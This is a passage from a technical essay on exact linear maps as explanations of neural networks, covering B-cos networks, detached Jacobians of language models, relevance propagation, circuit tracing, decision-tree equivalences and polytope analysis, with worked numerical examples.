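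Other exact splits are easy to construct. For any network, multiplying the input by f(x)/‖x‖² gives weights that reproduce the output at x:

| Weights | Values | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic weights | (0.537, 0.716) | 1.073 | 0.716 | 1.789 |
| Gradient | (0.358, 1.073) | 0.716 | 1.073 | 1.789 |
| Scaled copy of the input | (0.716, 0.358) | 1.431 | 0.358 | 1.789 |

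In a bias-free piecewise-linear network, the dynamic weights equal the gradient, because the gates stay constant near the input and only one linear map can reproduce the output throughout a region.

The B-cos unit has no such region. Its dynamic weights reproduce the output at (2, 1) and at positive multiples of it, which gives only one equation for two unknown weights. Adding any multiple of (1, −2) to the weights leaves the output at these inputs unchanged, because that vector is perpendicular to them. Treating the cosine factors as fixed gives the solution W(x). This is a reasonable convention, since the network does compute these factors and multiply by them, but other weights are also exact at x.

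The choice matters when someone uses the weights to predict a change. If x2 rises from 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.107. The gradient predicts this correctly, while the dynamic weights predict 0.072 because they leave out the effect of turning the input toward w. Neither set of scores correctly predicts the effect of removing a feature. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 1.149, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 1.069. The dynamic weights rank the two features correctly but greatly overstate the difference between them.

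### Accuracy and localization on ImageNet

Böhle and colleagues converted many standard designs to B-cos networks and trained them on ImageNet. They evaluated the maps with a *localization* test, in which they arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured the percentage of the positive contribution to a class's logit that came from that class's image. Randomly placed contributions would score 11% on the 3 × 3 grids used for convolutional networks and 25% on the 2 × 2 grids used for vision transformers.

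The table gives some of the 2023 results. Its last two columns are scores for integrated gradients.

| Design | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, B-cos | Localization, W(x) | Integrated gradients, same B-cos network | Integrated gradients, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 82.3% | 80.2% | 85.3% | 41.1% | 29.8% |
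| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 82.5% | 77.5% | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.8% | 57.6% | 39.8% |
| Vision transformer, base, with four convolutional layers first | 76.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

For older convolutional designs, the loss of accuracy is small, and much of it seems to come from dropping the biases. When Böhle and colleagues also trained the standard versions without biases, the B-cos versions did about as well or better, and the B-cos ResNet-50 was 2.4 points more accurate. The loss was larger for small transformers and for ConvNeXt, whose designers had closely tuned its training procedure. B-cos networks also take more computation, and in the 2022 experiments they took up to 60% longer to train and run than standard networks of the same size.

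The transformers' maps are incomplete because the networks add a learned vector to each image patch to record its position, and W(x)x leaves out what these vectors contribute. Attention, which combines information from different parts of an image, multiplies values by weights computed from the input, so W(x) can include it if you treat those weights as fixed.

The best evidence that alignment improves localization comes from CIFAR10, where Böhle and colleagues varied B without changing the rest of the design. As B rose from 1 to 2.5, localization improved significantly, while accuracy fell from 93.5% at B = 1 to 93.2% at B = 2 and 92.4% at B = 2.5. The network with B = 1 is piecewise linear, so its map was also exact. The improvement therefore came from making the map more specific to each class.

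### What the localization test measures

A high score means that the map changes with the class and highlights the right image in the grid. This rules out some useless maps, such as the scaled copy of the input, which divides its credit among the images in the same way for every class and so would do no better than chance on average.

The test doesn't measure which part of the correct image a map attributes the logit to. A map that attributed a wolf's logit entirely to the snow behind the wolf would get a perfect score. The test also assumes that the network uses only the correct image. If the network takes some evidence from a neighboring image, a faithful map loses points for showing it, as Böhle and colleagues acknowledge. They built the grids from images that each network classified correctly and with the most confidence, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the maps explain mistakes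 or low-confidence classifications.

The gap between W(x) and integrated gradients also does not establish that W(x) is more faithful. In the one-unit example, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same complete scores as gradient × input.

Removing pixels tests a map against the network's behavior more directly. In the 2021 experiments, Böhle and colleagues removed the pixels with the lowest contributions first and tracked the probability of the class. CoDA-Net's own maps did well on this test, which suggests that the pixels they ranked lowest mattered little. However, removing pixels makes the image unnatural, and the result is for CoDA-Nets rather than B-cos networks.

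### Converting networks that are already trained

Training a large network from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, start from existing ones. They first rewrite a standard network as a B-cos network with B = 1, without changing what it computes:

1. They extend the first layer to six color values. After the usual normalization, the three added values are the negatives of the original three. Giving the original values half their old weights and the added values the negatives of those halves produces the same sums as before.
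2. They keep the ReLUs, which are compatible with a dynamic-linear map.
3. They keep the weights at their existing lengths. When batch normalization follows a layer, it cancels any rescaling of that layer's output anyway.

They then raise B to 2, remove the biases and continue training so that the network can adapt. A converted DenseNet-121 reached the same accuracy 4.7 times faster than a B-cos version trained from scratch, and a small vision transformer did so 9 times faster. After a single pass through the data, the converted networks' maps looked similar to those of ordinary B-cos networks.

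Keeping the usual normalization makes a pixel of the average color zero in all six values, so the problem that the original encoding solved for black pixels returns for this medium shade. The maps also describe the converted network, whose weights and decisions can differ from the original's, so they can't explain a decision that the original network made.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can therefore classify images into categories it was not specifically trained on. They report that the converted model remained competitive at this kind of classification and provided detailed maps. *COMIX* (2025) uses B-cos networks to explain decisions through prototypes, which are representative examples.

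*B-cos LM* (2025) applies the conversion to the related language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. One test removes the words or word pieces that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. On this test, the B-cos explanations beat the best explanation method for ordinary models by 14.63 points on average. That comparison is between different networks, and the converted models could simply be more sensitive to missing words. But the B-cos explanations also beat other methods applied to the same converted model, which sensitivity alone can't explain.

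### Whether a recognizable picture is a faithful one

The maps of B-cos networks often look like the object in the photograph, down to its colors. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of what a network has learned, even when the map is exact. The scaled copy of the input in the table above is also exact, and it looks just like the photograph for any network.

Unlike such a copy, W(x) is a product of weights that the network learned and uses. But the display adds to the resemblance. Böhle and colleagues show only the pixels that contribute positively, so a viewer doesn't see the evidence against a class. They also rescale the weights of these pixels into valid colors and make pixels with small weights transparent.

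Two comparisons suggest that the display isn't responsible for the whole effect. Arya and colleagues applied the same kind of display to standard networks before raising B, and the results were hard to interpret. Böhle and colleagues found that, for ambiguous photographs, the maps for the two most likely classes highlighted different features. If the maps were just copies of the photograph, they would highlight the same features for both classes.

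The networks that used image edges as a bias had maps that were faithful but looked wrong, and Böhle and colleagues made the maps readable by changing what the networks did. Someone who judged the original maps only by their resemblance to the object would have rejected an accurate description of a strange strategy. Maps can also be useful because they show something other than the object. In a B-cos DenseNet, several units responded to watermarks, which can help a classifier if only some classes have watermarked photographs.

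A stronger test of understanding would measure whether people can use the maps to predict the network's output on a new or altered image. The 2023 evaluation of B-cos networks relies on localization scores and the researchers' own inspection. *B-cos LM* reports a study in which people rated its explanations significantly higher than those of other methods for human interpretability and human agreement. People may prefer an explanation because it highlights the words they would have chosen themselves. If the model relied on other words, they would then rate an accurate explanation lower.

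## Applying the method to language models

A B-cos network is designed to have an input-dependent linear map. You can also get one from an ordinary language model by changing only how you compute the gradient.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, its *embedding*. A stack of layers turns these vectors into a prediction of the next token. Nearly all language models use transformer layers. In each layer, *attention* moves information between tokens, and then a small feedforward network, the MLP, processes each token separately.

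### Why transformers have no regions

Three operations in a transformer are neither affine nor piecewise linear:

- *Attention* gives each token a weighted sum of vectors, called values, from itself and other tokens. A softmax computes the weights from products of two further sets of vectors, called queries and keys.
- *Normalization* divides a vector by a measure of its own size, such as the root mean square of its entries.
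- *Smooth activation functions* have no straight pieces. Swish, for example, is u × sigmoid(u), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and GELU has a similar shape. SwiGLU multiplies the Swish of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum.

The slope therefore changes continuously with the input, and no surrounding region shares one map. But each operation still multiplies something linear in its input by a factor that depends on the input, as a ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by a gate. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, holds these factors at their current values:

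1. Run the model on the text and keep the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the activation factors.
2. Treat all of them as constants. In attention, only the values can then vary. In Swish, only the u in front of the sigmoid can vary, and in SwiGLU, only the second weighted sum.
3. Differentiate the model's output vector with respect to each token's embedding. Deep-learning software can leave the chosen factors out of this calculation, or *detach* them, without changing the forward pass.
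4. Multiply each token's matrix of derivatives by that token's embedding, and add up the results.

The sum is the model's output vector y, from which its last layer computes the logits:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + ⋯ + J_k x_k.

The matrices J together form the *detached Jacobian*. Each matrix depends on the whole text but multiplies only its own token's embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. The formula has no offset because the method requires linear layers without biases. Many openly available models meet this requirement.

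Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input doesn't reproduce the output. For example, normalization divides (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, to give (0.85, 1.13). Multiplying the input by any positive number leaves this result unchanged, so the ordinary derivative times the input is zero. With the divisor held fixed at 3.54, the derivative times the input is (0.85, 1.13), which equals the output.

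### How exact the reconstruction is

Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the later version published in October 2025, uses 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B and reports errors below 10⁻¹³.

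The errors shrink as the precision of the arithmetic increases, which is expected for an algebraic identity. This confirms that the code detaches the right factors. It is not evidence about what the model has learned, because a transformer with random weights and no biases would pass the same test.

The published comparisons of output and reconstruction use a single prompt, "The bridge out of Marin is the". That is enough to check an identity but not to support general claims about how language models work. For the general claims, Golden adds 100 short phrases, such as "To see" and "Should take", and three examples of steering a model's text.

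The first title called the models locally linear, but the published version calls them *pointwise* linear, which is more accurate because the map reproduces the output only at the input where you computed it. For example, Swish outputs 1.762 at u = 2. Freezing the sigmoid there gives a detached slope of 0.881, while the true slope is 1.091. Raising u to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109, but the detached slope predicts 0.088. With a ReLU, the two slopes would agree until the gate flipped.

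Golden acknowledges that the matrices become extremely different a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. That is a fair reply to concerns about small changes to an embedding, but it doesn't help determine what the model would have predicted with one word changed. Replacing a word moves the input to a different embedding, where the old map isn't guaranteed to hold, so you have to run the model again. For the same reason, the distance to the nearest region boundary has no counterpart here.

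### Low rank and readable vectors

Golden analyzes the matrices with the singular value decomposition, as Mohan and colleagues did for image denoisers. The *stable rank* measures roughly how many directions a matrix uses. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and it equals 1 when the matrix uses a single direction. Over the 100 phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so the largest squared value made up about 94% and 99% of the sum, respectively.

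Golden infers that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation, but the singular values alone don't establish this. A direction with a smaller singular value can contribute more to the output than one with a larger value, as in the autoencoder of Druc and colleagues. One could test the inference by rebuilding the output from only the top few directions and checking whether the model still predicts the same token.

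The singular vectors can also be translated into words. The model's output layer converts the left singular vectors, which describe the output, and each right singular vector is matched to the words with the closest input embeddings. For the Marin prompt, Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and its left vectors decode to candidates such as "most" and "first". The right vectors decode to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", but also to words with no clear connection to the prompt.

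These results are less surprising than they look. The scaled copy of the input, which is exact for any network, has a counterpart for a text of k tokens, with this matrix for each token:

J_i = y x_iᵀ / (k‖x_i‖²).

These matrices also reproduce the output exactly, and each has a stable rank of 1. Their left vectors decode to the model's prediction, and their right vectors decode to the tokens of the prompt. Exactness, low rank and readable vectors therefore don't show that the detached Jacobian describes the computation any better than these matrices, which anyone can construct from the input and output alone.

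Golden also decodes the map from the input to each intermediate layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the decoded vectors are unintelligible in early layers, include words about bridges and exits by layer 25, and later prominently feature "only", the word the model predicts. This suggests when the prediction forms, although decoding each layer's output directly might show the same progression.

The evidence for the comparison of Llama and Qwen is weaker. Golden writes that Qwen's secondary vectors contain non-English tokens in nearly every example, but counts them in 38 of 100 phrases. Golden also writes that both models use their top vector for common, grammatically likely next words, but 21 of the 100 phrases fit this pattern.

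For the steering test, Golden computed the map at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's own activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the map captures real semantic representations. But if the map has close to one output direction, it produces roughly that direction whatever the new prompt is, much like the fixed vectors that researchers already add to activations to steer models. Three pilot examples aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

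### The frozen factor decides who gets the credit

Freezing is unambiguous for a ReLU, because its gate is constant near the input anyway. For a product of two varying quantities, someone has to choose which one to freeze. The simplest case is x1·x2 at (2, 3):

| Held fixed | Slope | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| x2 | (3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
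| Average of the two | (1.5, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Nothing (ordinary gradient) | (3, 2) | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The first three slopes all reproduce the output, so a reconstruction test can't choose among them. The ordinary gradient counts the product twice.

The same choice arises inside a real model. Suppose a SwiGLU unit computes Swish(x1) × x2 at the same input, which gives 5.28. Freezing the Swish factor, as Golden does, assigns all of this to x2. Freezing x2 and the sigmoid inside Swish instead gives the same output but assigns all of it to x1.

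Freezing the attention weights attributes the output to the tokens that supply the values and ignores how tokens affect where the model attends. For example, if a passage mentions several people and a question names one of them, the name may determine which sentence the model takes the answer from, but the attribution omits this effect. Freezing the weights is therefore reasonable for studying what information reached the output, but not why the model retrieved it.

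### Attribution rules for transformers

The same choice arises in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Its usual rule for activation functions passes all of a unit's relevance through unchanged, which for Swish amounts to freezing the sigmoid. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies attention-aware LRP to forecasting, writes the scores as the input times a gradient with modified backward rules. The calculation therefore has the same form as the detached Jacobian times the input and also needs only one backward pass per output.

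A 2022 method by Ali and colleagues stopped relevance from flowing through softmax and normalization, so it too treated the attention weights and divisors as constants. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions also left out the MLPs.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead let relevance through the softmax. If x_i is an attention score, s_i the weight that softmax computes from it, and R_i the relevance that reaches this weight, then the score receives

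x_i (R_i − s_i × the sum of all the R_j).

For example, softmax turns scores of 1 and 0 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 reaches the first weight and none reaches the second, the first score receives a relevance of 0.27 and the second receives 0. A hidden constant absorbs the other 0.73. Achtibat and colleagues defend this constant by pointing out that softmax turns a list of zeros into equal, nonzero weights, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. But the inputs' relevances no longer add up to the output unless the constant's share is included, much as gradient × input doesn't add up to the output in a network with biases.

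Achtibat and colleagues derive a rule without such a constant for the product of attention weights and values, and relate their treatment to the Shapley value. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value assigns half of the product x1·x2 to each factor, as in the third row of the table.

Splitting evenly avoids arbitrarily favoring one factor, but the result can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 1 by multiplying the first two numbers and then the third, repeated halving gives them scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 3. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 3, 1.5 and 1.5. The two networks compute the same function, so the scores violate implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients.

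Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than competing methods on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. They also used it to choose which neurons to change. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", disabling one neuron and activating another changed the model's answer from "Arctic" to "Desert". This kind of intervention tests whether the neurons identified by the attribution affect the model's output.

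Another test removes one token at a time and compares the effect on the output with that token's score. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines disagreements between the two. Some disagreement is unavoidable because scores that sum to the output can't always match the effects of removing features.

### Frozen attention in circuit tracing

The detached Jacobian maps the input to the output in one step. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead used frozen factors to connect intermediate steps. They studied an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

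They first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that approximates the outputs of the MLPs using units called *features*. A sparsity penalty keeps most features at zero on any token, so each is more likely to represent something recognizable, such as the word "digital" or the last digit of a number. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

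Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives an approximate copy of the model. For the 18-layer model, the copy made with the largest transcoder, which has 10 million features, agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't raise the figure.

To remove the remaining discrepancy on the one prompt being studied, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's error at each layer and token back in as a constant, and freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors. The resulting *local replacement model* reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinearities are the thresholds at which features switch on.

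Everything between features is now linear. The effect of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed slope, which is a gradient × input score for a hidden unit. The effects that reach a feature add up to its pre-activation. The error terms act like biases. They can contribute to later features, but the method does not explain where they come from.

The result is an *attribution graph*, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the features and other nodes while reducing the share of the behavior that the graph explains by 20%.

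Exact agreement here again follows from the construction, since the error terms would make up for a bad transcoder as well as for a good one. Ameisen and colleagues say that agreement doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism, and they test the graphs by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9, as separate paths would suggest. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues describe the results across prompts as generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

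A wrong graph could have failed these experiments, so they provide evidence of a kind that the error figures for the detached Jacobian can't. But Ameisen and colleagues also held the attention weights fixed during the interventions, so the tests can't detect effects that work by changing where the model attends. In one prompt, the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. The graph showed features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promoting the answer, "DAG", while "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by directing attention, which their method would miss.

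## Whether an exact map explains the mechanism

A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps that produce a network's behavior well enough to predict what happens when someone alters them. An exact affine map meets a different standard, since it reproduces the network's output. Researchers disagree about how much such a map explains.

### The case for equivalence

Chu and colleagues prove that a piecewise-linear network is mathematically equivalent to its set of regional linear classifiers. They call a model interpretable if its decision features, the weights that define its decision boundary, have a closed form. The set of regional classifiers meets that definition. As an explanation, it exactly matches what the network computes, unlike a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

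Sudjianto and colleagues make the same case by distinguishing post-hoc explanation, which treats a model as a black box and studies its responses, from intrinsic interpretability, which comes from the model's own structure. They place the regional maps in the second group because the maps are the network itself, rewritten. This matters to banks, which have to show that the variables in a credit model have the effects lenders expect and usually rely on the coefficients to show this for a regression. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) makes a more recent version of the argument. It turns a network into an exact tree with the regional equations at its leaves, and offers "ground truth explanations" in its subtitle.

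The theorem is undisputed, but equivalence alone can't make something an explanation, because the network's list of weights is also equivalent to the network. The regional maps need some further advantage over the weights. The obvious one is that people know how to read a linear model, but this applies to only one map at a time. Sudjianto and colleagues themselves cite the view that a complex model becomes interpretable through constraints such as sparsity, monotonicity, smoothness and linearity. Rewriting an ordinary network as regional maps provides linearity within each region but none of the other constraints.

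### What selects the map

In the example network, the function x1 + 3x2 − 1.5, which has no gates, matches the output throughout the triangle around (2, 1). At (3, 1), outside the triangle, the function gives 4.5 and the network gives 2.5. Someone who has only the slope and offset can't tell the network from this function, so they don't know why the network applies this map here and a different one nearby.

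Chu and colleagues' reply is that the region's inequalities describe the selection. The reply is stronger than they make it, because the same calculation also gives the map on the other side of each boundary. When a single gate opens, the map changes by that unit's pre-activation times the weight with which the unit reaches the output. At x1 = 2.5, the unit that opens has the pre-activation 2x1 − 5 and reaches the output with a weight of −2, so the new map is

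(x1 + 3x2 − 1.5) − 2(2x1 − 5) = −3x1 + 3x2 + 8.5.

This is the neighboring region's exact map. The added term is zero on the boundary, so the output doesn't jump there. For a unit in an earlier layer, the weight is the slope of the output with respect to that unit, with the later gates fixed.

The objection therefore applies only to a slope displayed without its inequalities. However, the large number of inequalities is a problem. Chu and colleagues could display theirs as pictures only because their networks were tiny.

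They also suggest what the selection is for. In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, where one region holds nearly all the training images, they compare the network's behavior to "divide and conquer" because it sets a few difficult images aside so that one linear classifier can separate the rest. By their own figures, though, most of the network's advantage over an ordinary logistic regression comes from a better linear classifier, not from the division into regions. The classifier in the large region is 89.4% accurate there, compared with 84.7% for the logistic regression on all the images. The network sets aside only 126 of 8,000 images, so even if the large region's classifier got every one of those wrong, it would still be 88% accurate on the whole set.

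### Scores without a region

Many published explanations contain only one score per feature, with no slope or inequalities. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such scores can be useless for predicting how a model responds to changes.

In their setting, a user wants to know how the output behaves as one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value, for example whether raising the feature raises the output. The user has only the scores, which come from a method that is complete and linear. Linearity here requires only that, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that uses the Shapley value, have both properties.

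The difficulty already appears with one feature. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 2 and these two functions:

p(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and q(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5).

p and q are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 for both. But at x = 2, p is rising and q is falling. If a user who sees a score of 1 answers "falling" with probability r, they are right about q with probability r and right about p with probability 1 − r. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the score and answered "falling" at random with probability r. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

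The example network shows both mistakes at (3, 1), where raising x1 lowers the output by 3 per unit. With a baseline of (0, 1), integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 2, which could be misread as meaning that raising x1 raises the output. With a baseline of (1, 1), the output is 2.5 at both the baseline and the input, so x1 gets a score of 0, which could be misread as meaning that x1 has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew the second kind of conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to show which eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival outcome.

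The theorem's assumptions are mild. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must put some weight outside the range that interests the user. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine one behavior near the input with many different behaviors farther away, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. The result is about the worst case. It shows that the user can't rule out the misleading models from the scores alone, without showing that training usually produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues go beyond the worst case with a result about average performance over polynomial models and with experiments on eight tabular and image data sets, where the methods also failed.

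None of this applies to an exact map with its region. The slope doesn't depend on a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues find simple gradients often more reliable for questions about small changes. The region's inequalities determine how small a change must be for the slope to hold. At (2, 1), x1 can move by 0.5 in either direction without leaving the region, so its slope of 1 completely answers the user's question for any δ below 0.5. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model many times.

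The theorem also seems not to apply to bias-free networks. With a baseline of zero, gradient × input is complete for them, but dividing a nonzero feature's score by its value still recovers the slope. The functions p and q above need biases to bend between 0 and 2.

### The steps inside the network

An exact map can give the output for a new input without showing how the output changes when someone alters the network. Suppose a researcher disables the second unit of layer 1 by setting h2 to zero, a procedure called *ablation*. At (2, 1), s1 rises from 3 to 4, s2 falls from −1 to −2, and the output rises from 3.5 to 4.5. The researcher can't predict this change from the slope (1, 3) and the offset −1.5, because h2 doesn't appear in them.

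Other networks can have the same map but respond differently when a unit is disabled. For example, ReLU(x1 + 3x2 − 2) + 0.5 has the same map on the same triangle but no second unit to disable. Even the maps on all regions together don't determine how a network computes its output. Splitting h2 into two identical units, each with half of its outgoing weights, leaves every region, map and output unchanged, but disabling one copy gives 4.0 instead of 4.5.

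The reply is to start the map at a hidden layer. From the first layer's outputs to the final output, the example computes

f = 2h1 − h2 + 0.5, as long as 2h1 − h2 > 0 and h1 + h2 ≤ 4.

Setting h2 to zero satisfies both conditions, and the formula correctly gives 4.5. Setting h1 to zero violates the first condition, so checking the conditions shows that the formula doesn't apply. It would give −0.5, while the network gives 0.5.

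So exact maps can predict interventions if they start at the layer where the intervention is made. I don't think the objection holds in general, though it does apply to the map from input to output. However, a map from one layer to the next is just the weight matrix with the columns of inactive units set to zero. A chain of such maps describes every step correctly but is about as hard to understand as the weights themselves.

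### Decision trees and the length of the list

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each branch ends in an answer, called a leaf. People can follow a branch easily, so trees are generally considered interpretable. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) rewrites a network as a tree by using one question for each unit in turn, which is whether the unit's pre-activation is positive. The answers for one layer determine the questions for the next, and each leaf holds an exact map. The example network's tree has four questions on every branch and 16 leaves, but no input can reach seven of them.

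Aytekin trained a network with two hidden layers of two leaky ReLUs to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree also has 16 leaves, but many of the questions are redundant. Checking whether x is below 0.32 is pointless once x is known to be below −1.16, for instance. Removing such questions leaves five maps:

| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
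| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This explains the network very well. Aytekin points out that the boundaries are not symmetric around zero, so the network did not learn that x² is symmetric. Aytekin also points out that the network must get less accurate as x moves outward, because the two outer pieces stay straight forever. At x = 5, the output is about 14.5 instead of 25. It would be hard to see any of this in the network's 13 weights and biases.

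The method doesn't scale. On a second toy problem, the tree needed 39 parameters and the network needed 15, although the tree used fewer arithmetic operations per input. With 64 units in the first layer, the unpruned tree has at least 2⁶⁴ branches, which Aytekin calls intractable. He extends the equivalence to smooth activation functions, but the tree is then infinitely wide, and he concedes that this might not be useful. Discarding the leaves that no training example reaches helps only sometimes. For example, the tree for the FICO credit network of Sudjianto and colleagues would keep almost as many leaves as there are rows in the training data.

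The questions are also harder, because each involves a weighted sum of all the features, whereas an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* also notes this difference. For a small image, that is a sum over 784 pixels.

*Locally Constant Networks* (Jaakkola and Lee) shows that M neurons are enough to represent a tree of this kind with 2^M leaves, because the branches share parameters. The written-out tree is long partly because it repeats the shared parts on every branch, which hides what the branches have in common. The equivalence also doesn't make large networks readable just because small trees are, since the same reasoning would make huge trees unreadable because large networks are.

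A list of maps too long for a person to read can still be useful, because a computer can search it. For example, if the slope for credit score is negative in every region, a higher score always lowers the predicted risk, since the output is continuous. A bank can verify this for the whole model with such a search, provided that the list includes the regions without training rows.

### Regions as units of analysis

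Even a short list of maps may describe the network in the wrong terms. The maps give a slope for each pixel, but a network that recognizes coats may well compute something like collars or sleeves on the way. Starting the map at a hidden layer gives a slope for each neuron instead, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*, and a neuron or group with one meaning is *monosemantic*.

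Many researchers therefore look for meaning in *directions*, which are weighted combinations of neurons. On this view, the direction of a layer's activations determines what they represent, and their size determines how strongly they represent it. Black and colleagues object that size can also change the meaning. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah. The example network behaves similarly. At (2, 1) the first layer's output is (2, 1). Multiplying that vector by 4/3 raises f from 3.5 to 4.5, but doubling it opens the last gate, which lowers f to 2.5.

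Black and colleagues propose regions as the unit of analysis instead. The activation patterns of a run of consecutive layers divide the space of hidden activations entering those layers into polytopes, and Black and colleagues define a feature as a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps. Neighboring polytopes differ by one gate, so their maps should usually be similar unless some weights are very large. The example is an exception, since a single gate changes its slope from (1, 3) to (−3, 3), but one gate matters less in a network with thousands. Black and colleagues tested three predictions of this proposal.

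Black and colleagues predicted that polysemantic directions would pass through several monosemantic regions. They used a clustering algorithm to group similar activations from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2, and most groups had one recognizable meaning, such as a type of animal, DNA sequences or an emotional state. Grouping by activation pattern alone also produced groups with recognizable meanings. One group in an early layer of GPT-2 contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular because, as Black and colleagues acknowledge, any method that groups sufficiently similar activations should find similar meanings. They also extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2, and these were largely monosemantic, which favors the view they set out to modify.

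**More boundaries should lie between different classes than within one.** The test was to count the gates that differed between two images and divide by the distance between their activation vectors, which gives a density of boundaries. In the trained InceptionV1, this density was lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes, and the gap grew toward the output. An untrained network showed no such pattern. The gap was small, although the p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ makes chance an implausible explanation.

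The prediction that scaling activations would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense was only partly correct. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the activations and zero, but scaling the activations up changed the class in places with few boundaries. One reason is that boundaries mark changes of affine map, and a network can change its decision without changing maps. Within a single region, a large enough movement can make one affine logit overtake another.

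Black and colleagues are not sure whether regions are worth the extra complexity. Their clustering puts each activation in exactly one group, so a picture of a dog in the snow can't belong to both a "dog" group and a "snow" group. A useful description would let such parts be combined. They suggest looking for features that can be combined in the activation patterns themselves, and leave attention as an open problem.

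Grouping regions also loses some of the maps' exactness. The regions in a group have similar but not identical maps, so a description of the group is an approximation, like the regressions that Sudjianto and colleagues fitted after merging regions.

### Accounts that hold across regions

An account of a mechanism usually has to hold for many inputs, across regions. Black and colleagues describe such an account for InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues had worked out how neurons in its early layers combine to detect curves. They then replaced the network's curve detectors with ones they wrote by hand, and performance fell very little. A mistaken account would probably have failed this test. The account also covers every image that the network processes, whereas an exact map covers one region. Researchers who use circuit tracing seek the same kind of evidence when they alter features to test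 a graph, although each graph starts from a single prompt.

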